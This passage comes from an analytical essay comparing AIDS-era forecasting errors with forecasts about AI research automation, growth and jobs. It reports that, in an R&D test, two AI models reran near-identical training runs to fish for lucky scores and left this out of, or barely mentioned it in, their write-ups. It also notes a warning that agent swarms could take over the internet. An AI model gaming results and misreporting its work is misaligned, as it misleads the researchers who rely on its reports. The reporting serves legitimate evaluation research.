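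The calculation also assumes that more thinking can make up for a fixed number of chips, although researchers need chips to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily researchers and chips can replace each other. They could do so easily in one version of the analysis, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of the experiments that matter. The second result would stop the explosion, and Whitfill and Wu could not tell from the data which version was right.

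The *AI 2027* group's 2025 simulation relied on judgements about how much AI would speed up algorithmic progress at each milestone. It assumed progress would be five times as fast once AI could replace the best programmers, 25 times as fast once it could replace the best AI researchers, and 2,000 times as fast at superintelligence. These multipliers largely set the speed of the scenario. A step that would take human researchers ten years takes two years at five times the normal pace and about five months at 25 times. The group's later AI Futures Model represents more of the process, including how well AI chooses experiments, but this adds inputs that are hard to measure.

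Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, links AI development to the whole economy. Spending on chips and research increases the computing power behind AI, which automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more of both. The user has to set how much computing power full automation would require. Chips and better algorithms together have recently raised the effective computing power of the largest training runs about twelvefold a year. At that pace, raising the requirement a thousandfold delays full automation by nearly three years, and estimates of the requirement differ by far more than a thousandfold.

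An audit of the inputs on GAO's lines might look like this:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Growth of computing power for training | Measured from known models and chips |
| Improvement in algorithms | Estimated, with a wide margin |
| Length of software tasks AI can complete | Measured on test tasks |
| Share of AI research that AI can do | Judgement |
| r, the return on research effort | Estimated from a few fields of software |
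| Whether thinking can replace experiments | Estimated, with opposite answers |
| Computing power needed for full automation | Judgement |

The measured inputs can be impressive. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, puts the time horizon at about 30 seconds as recently as 2022, and argues that AI can already automate a major component of AI research, the writing and testing of code. To cover the other components, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far AI automates each. These ratings are the researchers' own guesses, made explicit as the micro-level AIDS modellers' guesses were.

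Adding up improvements may also hide differences between kinds of improvement. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon that grew out of original mathematical work, cut the record by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Contestants credited AI systems with helping on four recent entries. If AI is mostly finding the easier improvements, early gains will overstate later ones, for much the same reason that HIV spread fastest before it had infected the most sexually active people.

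### Testing AI on a whole research project

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested one of the guessed inputs directly. They chose a recent paper in which human researchers introduced SDPO, a better way of training language models by having them learn from their own earlier mistakes. They then asked two AI models that had never seen the paper to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

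Neither came close. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared methods after equal training time. Claude Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Both models had rerun almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them.

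*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, reports a similar result. Researchers gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work.

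These failures can be consistent with rapid progress inside AI companies. If AI does half of the work of research in no time and people do the rest as before, research goes twice as fast. That is about the acceleration METR found at Anthropic and credited mostly to AI. To reach the 25-fold multiplier in the *AI 2027* simulation, AI would have to do 96% of the work. These tests examine the part AI does not yet do, which includes choosing a promising idea and noticing that a result is only noise. Researchers could also do more of whatever AI speeds up, so the true gain may be larger than this calculation suggests.

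SDPO is only one paper, and it is not typical research. It is a published success, while most human ideas about training never beat the existing methods. Nobody knows how often a good human researcher with the same 3,000 hours would have matched it, so the 15% is not a comparison with an average researcher. Owen and Bye describe progress as "exceptionally fast" and say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

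Owen and Bye plan to repeat the test with more papers, which could replace one of the simulators' guesses with a series of measurements. By the time they published, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had come out, and both showed signs of having memorised SDPO from their training data. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, though it fell short of the original. A paper can therefore test invention only in models trained before it appeared, so continuing the series will require new papers for each generation of models.

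## Forecasting the effects on society

Hospital administrators and labour ministers can do little with a count of infections or AI users until someone estimates the resulting costs or changes. Forecasters usually multiply the number of cases by an effect per case, so an error in either figure carries into the result. If both figures are 50% too high, the result is 125% too high.

Britain's figures at the end of 1986 show how much one uncertain number can change a forecast. *The AIDS Virus* (Wells, 1986) gave 548 reported AIDS cases and an estimate that 60 times as many people, about 33,000, were infected. Until shortly before then, studies had suggested that about 10% of infected people would develop AIDS, or about 3,300 patients. Newer studies put the proportion at 20% to 30%, or up to 9,900 patients. Wells warned that longer observation could change the proportion again. Without treatment,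 nearly all of the 33,000 would eventually have fallen ill.

### RAND's bill for AIDS

In *The Costs of Treating AIDS under Medicaid* (1987), Pascal, an economist at the RAND Corporation, estimated what the epidemic would cost between 1986 and 1991. Medicaid is the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. The project took five months, and Pascal called the results only best estimates. The Los Angeles Times printed the inputs in *Who Will Pay the Bill for AIDS Treatment?*

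| | Low | Middle | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS cases | 220,000 | 400,000 | 750,000 | 3.4 |
| Cost per case | $70,000 | $94,000 | $150,000 | 2.1 |
| Share of cases on Medicaid | 30% | 45% | 60% | 2.0 |
| Share of their costs that Medicaid pays | 50% | 60% | 70% | 1.4 |
| National cost | $15.4bn | $37.6bn | $112.5bn | 7.3 |
| Cost to Medicaid | $2.3bn | $10.2bn | $47.3bn | 20 |

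Three of the four input ranges are fairly narrow, but multiplying all four gives a Medicaid bill that varies by a factor of 20. The widest range is for the number of cases, and its top figure of 750,000 was the highest upper bound in any of the 13 forecasts that GAO reviewed. That figure came from the mismatched assumptions described earlier, very many infections and a very short incubation period.

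Experts thought the middle estimate was more likely to be too low than too high. Pascal told the newspaper that 400,000 was probably "lowish", because new studies suggested that half or even all infected people would develop AIDS, instead of 20% to 30%. The chief actuary of the health insurers' association said that AIDS costs had tended to fall at the high end of the range, and that the top estimate might deserve serious consideration. The new studies were right about how many infected people would eventually fall ill, but the incubation period was about ten years, so most of them would do so after 1991. Raising the 1991 forecast because of these studies therefore made it less accurate.

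RAND's projection of 400,000 cases was 69% too high, measured against the 237,000 reported diagnoses used earlier. In June 1991, the government economist Fred Hellinger estimated the lifetime cost of treating an AIDS patient at about $85,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Costs Will Nearly Double by 1994* (1991). RAND's estimate of $94,000 was 11% higher, or somewhat more after inflation. Multiplying 237,000 by $85,000 gives $20 billion, so RAND's total of $37.6 billion was 87% too high.

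RAND's middle column implies that Medicaid would pay 27% of the total, close to the 1989 estimate of about 25% cited in *Studying the Cost of HIV-related Illnesses*. Most of the error in RAND's middle estimate therefore came from the forecast of cases, the one input that economists had to take from epidemiology.

Actual spending by the end of 1991 was probably less than $20 billion. RAND had counted every patient's lifetime cost, including care that patients still alive in 1992 had yet to receive. Annual spending was estimated at $1.1 billion for 1986, $2.6 billion for 1988 and $4.4 billion for 1991. If spending rose evenly between those years, the six-year total was about $17 billion, close to RAND's low estimate. This total is rough because the annual figures are estimates from separate studies.

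RAND's method also left out patients who had HIV but not yet AIDS. Hellinger estimated that treating them cost $1.4 billion in 1991, almost a quarter of all spending on HIV, because doctors had begun to give them AZT and other expensive drugs. The care of AIDS patients was changing too, so a cost per case based on the first patients could not stay accurate for long. In New York State, the hospital share of the monthly cost of treating an AIDS patient fell from 88% in 1988 to 67% in 1994, while the drug share rose from 5% to 16%.

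The national cost of HIV was never the main problem. In 1991 HIV accounted for less than 1% of American health spending. In 1988 Bloom and Carliner had multiplied the Coolfont forecast of 270,000 cases by at most $80,000 each. They called the total, no more than $22 billion, small for the country but more serious for New York and San Francisco. RAND had also warned that the burden would fall hardest on public hospitals and on a few states that already had many cases.

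### Predictions that African populations would shrink

AIDS deaths could also slow or reverse population growth. In late 1989 the United Nations and the World Health Organization asked six teams to model the same hypothetical African country, whose population would be growing by 3% a year in 2010 without AIDS. *Models of the Demographic Effect of AIDS* (Stoto, 1993) compared their results. Under the worst assumptions, growth fell to zero or below in four of the six models.

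Those assumptions confused the risk per sexual act with the risk per partnership. The worst case gave each act with an infected person a 10% chance of transmission, but 10% was roughly the best estimate for a whole partnership. The workshop assumed that husbands who also visited prostitutes had sex with their wives 104 times a year. At 10% per act, the chance that an infected spouse would infect the other within a year is 1 − 0.9^104, or more than 99.99%.

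Even so, a group led by Roy Anderson, who had worked with May on the reproduction number, reached a similar conclusion from other models. In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported the group's projection that the populations of the worst-hit African countries would begin to shrink within 20 years. The group had been more cautious in a scientific journal, writing of "a few or many decades". Anderson hoped to alert governments, but an unnamed State Department official concluded that Africa no longer needed investment in family planning. Stoto pointed out that other modellers had not reproduced the result.

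Gregson, Nyamukapa and colleagues, including Anderson, tested these forecasts in Manicaland, a province of eastern Zimbabwe (*Critique of early models of the demographic impact of HIV/AIDS*, 2007). Their data came from 12 sites, including small towns, tea and forestry estates, roadside settlements and farming villages. Between 1998 and 2000, fieldworkers listed every household, interviewed 80% of the eligible adults and tested their blood for HIV (Gregson, Mugurungi and colleagues, *Documenting and explaining the HIV decline in east Zimbabwe*, 2017). They returned every two or three years and recorded who had died, moved or joined a household. The study could therefore measure deaths in the general population without relying on clinics.

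Imperial College London's *HIV's impact in Zimbabwe explored in new research* (2007) reports that 32.8% of people aged 15 to 54 had HIV in the towns, 22.2% on the estates and 17.3% in the villages. The death rate was double what it would have been without the epidemic, and women had 8% fewer children. Even so, births exceeded deaths in every type of community. In the towns, HIV cut population growth from 2.9% a year to 1.0%.

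The table compares the towns with the six models on their intermediate assumptions.

| | HIV prevalence | Population growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Auvert | 31.0% | 0.5% |
| Dietz | 21.2% | 1.5% |
| Brouard | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Bulatao | 39.5% | 2.5% |
| US Interagency Working Group | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Palloni | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Towns in eastern Zimbabwe, 1998–2005 | 32.8% | 1.0% |

The comparison is rough, because the models ran for 25 years from 1985 and may not have counted prevalence over the same ages. But it shows two kinds of error. Palloni's model projected far too few infections. Bulatao's projected more infections than the towns had, yet its population grew more than twice as fast as theirs, so its error was in how infection affected deaths and births. Auvert's model came close on both infections and population growth.

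The models correctly predicted that HIV would greatly increase deaths, and most correctly predicted that population growth would slow without reversing. HIV prevalence in Manicaland peaked within the intermediate range of the early predictions, but the effect on the population was more severe than the models had suggested. The most pessimistic models overestimated the spread of HIV, and therefore its effect on the population, because they extended its early growth too far or left out differences in how people behaved and how easily they passed on the virus.

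The models also wrongly projected almost no change in the dependency ratio, the number of children and old people for each person of working age. In Manicaland it fell from 1.21 to 0.78. AIDS killed many people of working age, which raised the ratio, but the birth rate was falling for other reasons as well, and this had a larger effect.

Similar forecasts continued for more than a decade. In 2000 USAID, the American aid agency, expected the populations of Botswana, South Africa and Zimbabwe to be shrinking by 2003, and life expectancy in many southern African countries to fall to near 30 by 2010. In 2004 the U.S. Census Bureau thought all three populations were already shrinking. But South Africa's census count rose from 44.8 million in 2001 to 51.8 million in 2011, and the other two countries also grew. South African life expectancy stopped falling in the low fifties. Treatment helps explain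 why the forecasts for 2010 failed, but not the one for 2003, because hardly anyone in the region had treatment by then. That earlier forecast probably failed partly because estimates of HIV prevalence, which relied on antenatal clinics, were too high.

### Economies, armies and governments

Forecasts of economic damage also depended on an assumption about how well survivors could replace the people who died. Way and Over calculated, as Stoto describes, that a typical African economy would keep growing but could end up as much as 22% smaller than it would have been without AIDS. Over 25 years, that is a loss of about one percentage point of growth a year. The loss per person would be smaller, because the population would be smaller too.

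Suppose, as in a textbook model, that labour accounts for 65% of output and machines, land and buildings for the rest. If a tenth of the workers die and everything else stays the same, output falls to 0.9^0.65 = 0.934 of its former level, a loss of 6.6%. The remaining workers have more land and equipment each, so output per worker rises by 3.8%. Economists then had to subtract the cost of sickness, medical bills paid out of savings, and the loss of skilled people. Most estimates put the loss for African countries at between 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points of growth a year.

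Bell, Devarajan and Gersbach, in *The Long-run Economic Costs of AIDS* (2003), thought this approach ignored the worst damage. Children learn much of what they know from their parents, and orphans who leave school early will have less to teach their own children. In their model of South Africa, this loss compounds until the economy collapses within a few generations, unless the government acts. They assumed much the same epidemic as the other economists, but their forecast was far worse because they changed the assumption about what can be replaced.

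Neither view is easy to test. In 1997, Bloom and a different co-author, Ajay Mahal, compared 51 countries and found that AIDS had no significant effect on growth in income per person between 1980 and 1992, but most African deaths came later. African economies overall then grew faster in the 2000s, when deaths from AIDS peaked, than in the 1990s. But the forecasts compared an economy with AIDS to the same economy without it, which nobody can observe, and high commodity prices may have hidden a real loss. Bell and colleagues also modelled a collapse that would happen only if nothing was done, and that was still generations away.

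Later economists tried to represent more of the steps between infection and income. *HIV/AIDS, growth and poverty in KwaZulu-Natal and South Africa* uses one model to project the population with and without AIDS. A second model converts these projections into a workforce by occupation, adjusted to HIV rates from a survey of workers in firms, and the results feed an economy-wide analysis of growth and poverty. The survey was an improvement because the effect on output depends on which workers fall ill. But an error in the number of infections at the beginning would still affect every later step.

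Political forecasts had less evidence behind them. In January 2000, the US National Intelligence Council's *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States* forecast that AIDS would spread among political and military elites in poor countries and intensify struggles for power. That month, the UN Security Council debated AIDS in Africa as a threat to peace. Many officials repeated the claim that soldiers were several times as likely as civilians to have HIV, and concluded that armies would be too weak to keep order.

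Alex de Waal, a specialist in African famine and conflict, argued in 2003 that AIDS could damage governments because institutions rely on adults who live long enough to become good at their jobs. His 2006 book, *AIDS and Power: Why There Is No Political Crisis – Yet*, explained why this had not happened. *AIDS, Security and the Military in Africa*, a study by Whiteside, de Waal and Gebre-Tensae published the same year, found little support for the claim that AIDS would weaken armies. Recruits were mostly young men, an age group with few infections, many armies tested them before enlistment, and armies are used to replacing people. In a 2010 review of later research, de Waal concluded that the fears of national crisis had not come true and that the effects on government were easier to find at the local level.

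### Families and orphans

Although the national totals changed less than many forecasters feared, AIDS was disastrous for the families it struck. *Adult Mortality and Consumption Growth in the Age of HIV/AIDS* (Beegle, De Weerdt and Dercon, 2008) followed people in the Kagera region of Tanzania from 1991 to 2004. When an adult in a household died, the survivors' consumption fell by 7% within five years. Other households were meanwhile getting richer, so the bereaved ended up 19 percentage points behind the average. In related work in Kagera, children who lost their mothers before the age of 15 completed about a year less schooling and were about two centimetres shorter as adults.

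Economists who looked only at national income could have missed most of the harm AIDS did to households. If 5% of households lose a member and consumption in those households falls by 7%, average consumption falls by 0.35%, which one good harvest could hide.

By the mid-2000s about 12 million children in sub-Saharan Africa had lost a parent to AIDS. Stoto noted in 1993 that modellers concentrated on total population and knew little about orphans or family structure. Other researchers anticipated social harm but did not quantify it. *The Social Impact of AIDS in Sub-Saharan Africa*, for example, raised the possibility that frightened parents would take daughters out of school and push them into early arranged marriages.

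The few forecasters who counted orphans could do it well. In 1992 Liomba and colleagues projected the epidemic in Malawi to 2000, assuming that either 2% or 1% of adults would become infected each year. *Comparison of Projected and Actual Outcomes of the HIV/AIDS Epidemic in Malawi* (Rajan and Sokal, 2009) checked the projections against later figures from Malawi's National AIDS Commission. Sokal had worked on the original forecast. The table also shows the results when Rajan and Sokal replaced the starting HIV prevalence, which had been too high, with the commission's later estimate.

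| Malawi in 2000 | 1992 projection, low to high | High projection, corrected start | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with HIV | 10.1–18.8% | 13.9% | 11.8% |
| AIDS deaths in the year | 42,000–65,000 | 53,430 | 70,000 |
| Children orphaned by AIDS | 275,000–365,000 | 314,940 | 342,000 |
| Population | 10.8–11.5 million | 11.4 million | 10.8 million |

The original high projection overstated HIV prevalence by more than half but understated deaths by only 7%. Correcting the starting prevalence made the projected prevalence much more accurate, but the projected deaths were then 24% too low. The model must have produced too few deaths for a given number of infections, and the excess infections had partly hidden this error. The commission's figures are also estimates, so errors in them may explain some of the mismatch. Still, an accurate forecast of effects is weak evidence that the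 steps leading to it were right.

### From one percent to explosive growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ even more widely. The low end comes from multiplication much like RAND's. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) multiplies the share of tasks that AI could affect (20%) by the share of those where it would pay (23%), both given earlier, and by a cost saving of 14.4%. The result is a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years (0.2 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066). Extra investment brings the gain in output to about 1%. Doubling all three inputs would make the productivity gain eight times as large, or 5.3%. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) puts other plausible values into the same framework and gets a median of 0.68 percentage points a *year*, or about 7% over a decade.

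At the other extreme, some economists and AI researchers think that advanced AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year. At that rate, it would be almost 14 times its present size after ten years. Adjusting the inputs to Acemoglu's calculation cannot produce growth close to this, because the calculation assumes that AI makes a fixed set of tasks cheaper once.

The two camps disagree about whether production will always need people for something that machines cannot do. If it will, extra machines bring diminishing returns. With the textbook shares used above, doubling capital raises output by only 27%, because the number of workers stays the same. If AI and robots can do everything people do, including research and building more robots, doubling the machines doubles output, and the extra output can be invested in more machines.

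Full replacement would not be enough for explosive growth, however. In the simplest model, the growth rate is the share of output invested, multiplied by annual output per dollar of capital, minus the rate at which capital wears out. Today a dollar of capital produces about 33 cents a year, and a country might invest 22% of its output and lose 5% of its capital to wear. That gives growth of 0.22 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 2%. Growth of 30% would require something like a dollar of annual output per dollar of capital, with 40% of output invested and 10% wear. People who forecast explosive growth therefore also expect AI research to make machines much cheaper or better.

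Acemoglu's estimate has the same weakness as RAND's cost per patient, because it holds constant a number measured on early cases. As Erdil objected, AI should be able to do many more tasks by 2034. The best models already complete much longer software tasks than those of 2024 did, so holding the share of affected tasks at 20% probably makes the forecast too low. The forecasts of explosive growth rest on a bolder assumption, that the last tasks needing people will disappear. Models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, and much of the economy involves physical work, where AI has less of a record. Extrapolating the recent trend in AI abilities would give a gain well above 1% by 2034, but 30% growth depends on abilities that nobody has yet observed.

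### What data centres add to GDP

AI's clearest effect on American output in 2026 comes from building it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, November 2026) estimates that data centre construction has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The accompanying stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%.

The first figure is small compared with the amount of money involved because GDP counts only what a country produces. When an American company buys a $100 million batch of servers made abroad, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and because statisticians subtract imports, GDP does not change. Only local work, such as construction and installation, adds to GDP, and Furman notes that most of the money is spent on imports.

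None of this tests either Acemoglu's forecast or the explosive one, since both concern what people gain by using AI. Construction adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses the building, but only while it continues, and the effect of the stock market would reverse if share prices fell far enough. Furman finds the signs of higher productivity from using AI "debatable and not large". In 2026, that is consistent with either a small eventual effect or a large one with a long lag.

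### Young workers

Forecasters of job losses have a poor record, partly because they treated occupations as units that a machine either replaces or leaves alone. In 2013 Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Three years later Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn estimated 9% by looking at the different tasks that people in the same occupation do. American payrolls grew by about 20 million jobs over the decade after the first forecast. Many workers in the "high risk" jobs gave part of their work to machines and spent more time on the rest, and employers created other jobs.

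More recent warnings concern entry-level office work. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said that AI could eliminate half of these jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Evidence from 2026 does not show effects on that scale, but it does not rule out some job losses from AI.

- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
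- In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026). It found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed.
- In Canada, a Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

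The French findings fit together because hiring is to employment what incidence is to prevalence. Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff, loses 100 a year and normally hires 100 young people to replace them. If it cuts hiring by 30%, its staff shrinks by only 3% in the first year, even though a school-leaver's chance of a job there has dropped by 30%. A forecaster who watches only total employment will notice the change late.

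The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for the whole decline. Interest rates rose sharply at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and software companies, which employ many people in exposed jobs, were cutting back after a hiring boom. Either could have widened the gap between exposed and other occupations without AI. The American and French studies are still evidence of a real difference, because young people in exposed work did worse than others in both countries, but it remains uncertain how much of that difference AI caused.

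If AI did cause the American gap, the effect would barely show in national employment figures. Suppose young people in the most exposed jobs would normally make up 2% of the workforce. A 19% shortfall among them would lower total employment by less than 0.4%, and by even less if some of them found other work. The loss would still be large for the people affected, as it was for the bereaved households in Kagera. A forecast of AI's effect on jobs should therefore give figures by age and occupation as well as the national unemployment rate.

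### Who replaces whom

Many forecasts of what AIDS would do to economies and armies were too gloomy because they underestimated how readily other people could take over the jobs of those who died. In countries with high unemployment, there were often many candidates. Forecasts of mass unemployment from AI might be too gloomy for the same reason, and the record of *The Future of Employment* seems to support this, though the comparison may not hold.

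The most important difference between AIDS and AI is their effect on the demand for workers. AIDS reduced the number of workers while their work still needed doing, so employers had a reason to hire whoever remained. AI takes over the work itself, so the people it displaces need other work. People displaced by earlier machines found it because a machine that could weave could not also keep accounts or nurse the sick. A general-purpose AI might learn the new jobs as quickly as displaced people did. If it became better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, the adjustment that protected employment after 2013 would no longer work.

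The direction of AI's effect is also less certain than it was for AIDS. More AIDS deaths would clearly harm the families concerned, and economists disagreed only about the size of the wider damage. If AI makes software cheaper, companies could commission so much more of it that they employ more programmers, or AI could do the extra work as well. A forecaster who multiplies the number of exposed jobs by a fixed rate of loss assumes that employment will fall.

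The Tanzanian researchers could measure the harm from AIDS because they had interviewed the same people before and after a death. Statisticians could do the same for AI by recording the later jobs and pay of young people who entered exposed occupations in 2022, including those who left them. The shortfall in exposed jobs would overstate the harm if most of these workers soon found work that paid as well, and understate it if their pay stayed lower for years, since some of them would count as employed again.

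## Allowing for what people do in response

A forecast of job losses from AI usually assumes that workers will not retrain and governments will not restrict the software, so it gives the number to expect if people carry on as they are. In the Coolfont projection, Morgan and Curran likewise assumed that past trends would continue. They warned that effective drugs, if they soon became widely available, could change the course of the disease in people already infected.

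Readers tend to drop the condition attached to a projection, and the forecasters made that easy in 1986. Morgan and Curran described their projections as a basis for planning and called them conservative because doctors did not report every case. They also wrote, without qualification, that AIDS would become an even more serious problem over the next five years. By 1988 economists were multiplying the projected 270,000 cases by the cost of treating a patient to estimate the national cost.

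On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay on the danger from swarms of AI agents. Given the accelerating pace of development, Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm might be "capable of taking over the entire internet", and that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails. Within a day, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quoted the passage but summarised it as a warning that rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. The summary gave only the earliest date and left out the conditions.

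### Infections that had already fallen

Much of the behaviour change missing from the Coolfont projection had happened before the forecasters met. In *Projecting the Number of New AIDS Cases in the U.S.*, Bloom and Glied (1992) found that extrapolation and back-calculation had both tended to project too many cases, often by a wide margin, especially among gay and bisexual men and people who received blood or blood products. The main reason was that the rate of new infection among gay men had dropped considerably, starting in 1983–85. They found no evidence that AZT and other preventive treatment explained the errors.

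Some evidence of this change was available in 1986. Karon and colleagues report that rectal gonorrhoea cases in men fell by at least half in several American cities between 1982 and 1984. Gonorrhoea usually causes symptoms within days, so its case counts reflect a change in sexual behaviour almost at once, whereas AIDS case counts take years to do so.

Morgan and Curran acknowledged that earlier prevention might make their projections too high for people with haemophilia and transfusion recipients, but did not say the same of gay men. They expected efforts to prevent future infections to have "little impact on the number of cases occurring before 1990" because of the long incubation period. That was right for a campaign starting in 1986. But by the incubation estimates used earlier, about a quarter of people infected in 1983 would have developed AIDS by 1989, so infections avoided in 1983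 had already lowered the case count by then.

Bloom and Glied proposed a method that combines information about rates of new infection with what researchers knew about how cases arise. This made its results depend far less on the assumed incubation period than those of back-calculation. For the two patient groups they studied, it was also much more accurate through 1990 than extrapolation.

For 1995 the new method projected 22,000 fewer new cases than extrapolation, a difference of 36%, which implies about 39,000 cases compared with 61,000. That year is a fairer test than the years through 1990, whose results were largely known when Bloom and Glied published. The CDC's 1999 table lists 69,172 diagnoses for 1995, but it includes people who qualified only under the 1993 definition. In the CDC's figures for 1992, 71% of cases met the older definition. If the same share applied in 1995, the comparable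 number is about 49,000. By this rough estimate, the new method was too low by about as much as extrapolation was too high.

Bloom and Glied also projected that people who injected drugs would replace gay and bisexual men as the largest group of AIDS patients, but that did not happen nationally. Information about past infections improved the forecast of the total but was not enough to predict what each group would do next.

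### How much AZT explains

The specialists at the CDC's 1989 workshop gave treatment a larger role than Bloom and Glied did. They were trying to explain why growth in diagnoses had slowed suddenly in mid-1987, a few months after the FDA approved AZT. In trials, the drug cut patients' risk of developing AIDS by about two-thirds, at least for a time. According to Karon and colleagues, Mitchell Gail's group calculated that treating 5,000 to 7,000 gay or bisexual men who had severely weakened immune systems but not yet AIDS, early in 1987, could account for the slowdown among gay and bisexual men in the second half of the year.

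The manufacturer supplied AZT to more than 10,000 people between March and September 1987. An estimated 4,000 of them, based on a 4% sample, were men of the kind Gail's group had considered. If the effect was proportional to the number treated, AZT would explain between 57% and 80% of the slowdown. The true share was probably lower, because some of the men started treatment too late in the year for it to have the effect Gail's group had calculated.

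The workshop group thought a fall in past infections alone could not have caused such an abrupt change. Suppose 2,000 people a year have caught the virus for long enough that 2,000 a year also develop AIDS, and then infections suddenly halve. With the incubation estimates used earlier, yearly AIDS cases would be only 8% lower after five years, 12% after six and 16% after seven. The incubation period spreads the effect of a sudden drop in infections over many years of diagnoses, whereas a drug given to people about to fall ill reduces diagnoses within months.

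Rosenberg, Gail and colleagues (1991), in *National AIDS incidence trends and the extent of zidovudine therapy*, compared groups of patients and found further evidence that treatment had helped reduce AIDS cases. After mid-1987 there were fewer cases than expected among gay men, adults with haemophilia and people infected by transfusion, but not among heterosexuals who injected drugs or people infected through heterosexual contact. The shortfall was marked among white gay men in New York, Los Angeles and San Francisco, where many patients with severe immune damage had received zidovudine (AZT). Drug users in New York had received little. The researchers could not explain the trends by assuming that infections had stopped earlier, and concluded that AZT had been one factor.

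The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the groups with the most access to AZT were often those where infections had already fallen. Gay men had changed their behaviour, and screening had protected people who received blood. Among drug users, infections were still rising towards a peak in 1988–90, according to the later reconstruction. So the differences in infections would have produced much the same pattern across groups as treatment.

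AZT also postponed AIDS without preventing it. Suppose doctors start treating 4,000 people every year and the drug delays each person's illness by one year. New AIDS cases drop in the first year because the treated people who would have fallen ill are still well. In the second year they fall ill, while the drug protects a new group of about the same size, so cases return to their old level. AZT could keep lowering the yearly count only if its use kept growing or the delays grew longer. Its use did grow, and a San Francisco study found that by 1989, 73% of the gay men most likely to benefit, who had low CD4 counts and knew they were infected, were taking it.

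The two findings are largely compatible because they concern different errors. AZT probably caused part of the sudden slowdown in 1987, and fewer infections caused most of the overshoot that had built up by 1991. The count under the 1987 definition was flat in 1991 and 1992, which supports this, because a slowdown due only to a temporary drug effect should have worn off. But treatment was still spreading in those years, and nobody has separated the two effects exactly.

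Forecasters in 1989 needed to know why growth in AIDS diagnoses had slowed. If AZT was the cause, growth would resume once most eligible patients had the drug, but not if infections had fallen. The workshop's projection for 1993 reflected this doubt, ranging from 61,000 to 98,000 diagnoses.

### Combination therapy in 1996

No projection of the 1980s included the treatment that ended the rise in deaths. Forecasters knew that a drug might sharply reduce deaths, but could not predict when one would arrive. A 1995 forecast that American AIDS deaths would stay level would have been too high by a factor of 2.7 within three years, even with perfect data on infections.

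*The risk of AIDS-defining events is decreasing over time*, a study of German patients whose infection dates were approximately known, found that the risk of developing AIDS fell by 80% between the years before 1997 and the most recent treatment period. Most of the drop came in two steps, after 1997 and after 2007. The second came from better use of the same general approach to treatment, so a forecaster who had allowed for the new drugs in 1997 could still have been too pessimistic ten years later.

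Treatment reduces AIDS cases and deaths but also increases the number of people living with HIV, because they survive longer. Karon and colleagues noted in 1990 that these survivors could infect more people unless the drugs also made them less infectious, as later drug combinations did.

The Institute of Medicine's *Preparing for the Future of HIV/AIDS in Africa* (2011) points out that most people who would need treatment over the next decade already had the virus. This made the number needing drugs much easier to forecast than the number of deaths, which depended on how many people governments and donors chose to treat. Planners could use the forecast of need without having to predict deaths.

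### Did the AIDS forecasts change behaviour?

Gay men had changed their behaviour before the Public Health Service published any projection, so they were responding to the epidemic and to what friends, doctors and community groups told them about it. Evidence that people changed their behaviour because of a forecast is much harder to find.

If the Coolfont projection had frightened many people into safer behaviour, new infections should have fallen after June 1986. In the later reconstruction, the large drop came before the projection, and infections held steady at about 84,000 a year afterwards. The projection may still have had an effect, since infections might have risen without the publicity.

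Even a very strong response could not have made the 1991 projection badly wrong, because AIDS takes years to develop after infection. Harris estimated in 1987 that infections after 1985 would add about 30,000 cases by the spring of 1991. If Coolfont had ended all transmission at once, the total would have been only about 11% below the projected 270,000.

The Public Health Service based its prevention plan on the projections, and the State Department official who dismissed family planning in Africa was reacting to forecasts of shrinking populations. The official's reaction shows that a mistaken forecast can do harm even if it doesn't change the number it predicts. In 1993 Rothenberg nevertheless defended bold forecasts, writing that they "demand a response" and that stopping the epidemic mattered more than predicting it correctly. Rothenberg was discussing a prediction that AIDS would spread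 from poor inner cities to prosperous suburbs. Rothenberg thought it might well be wrong, partly because control efforts would probably confine the epidemic, but still wanted people to debate it.

### Calls to slow AI in 2026

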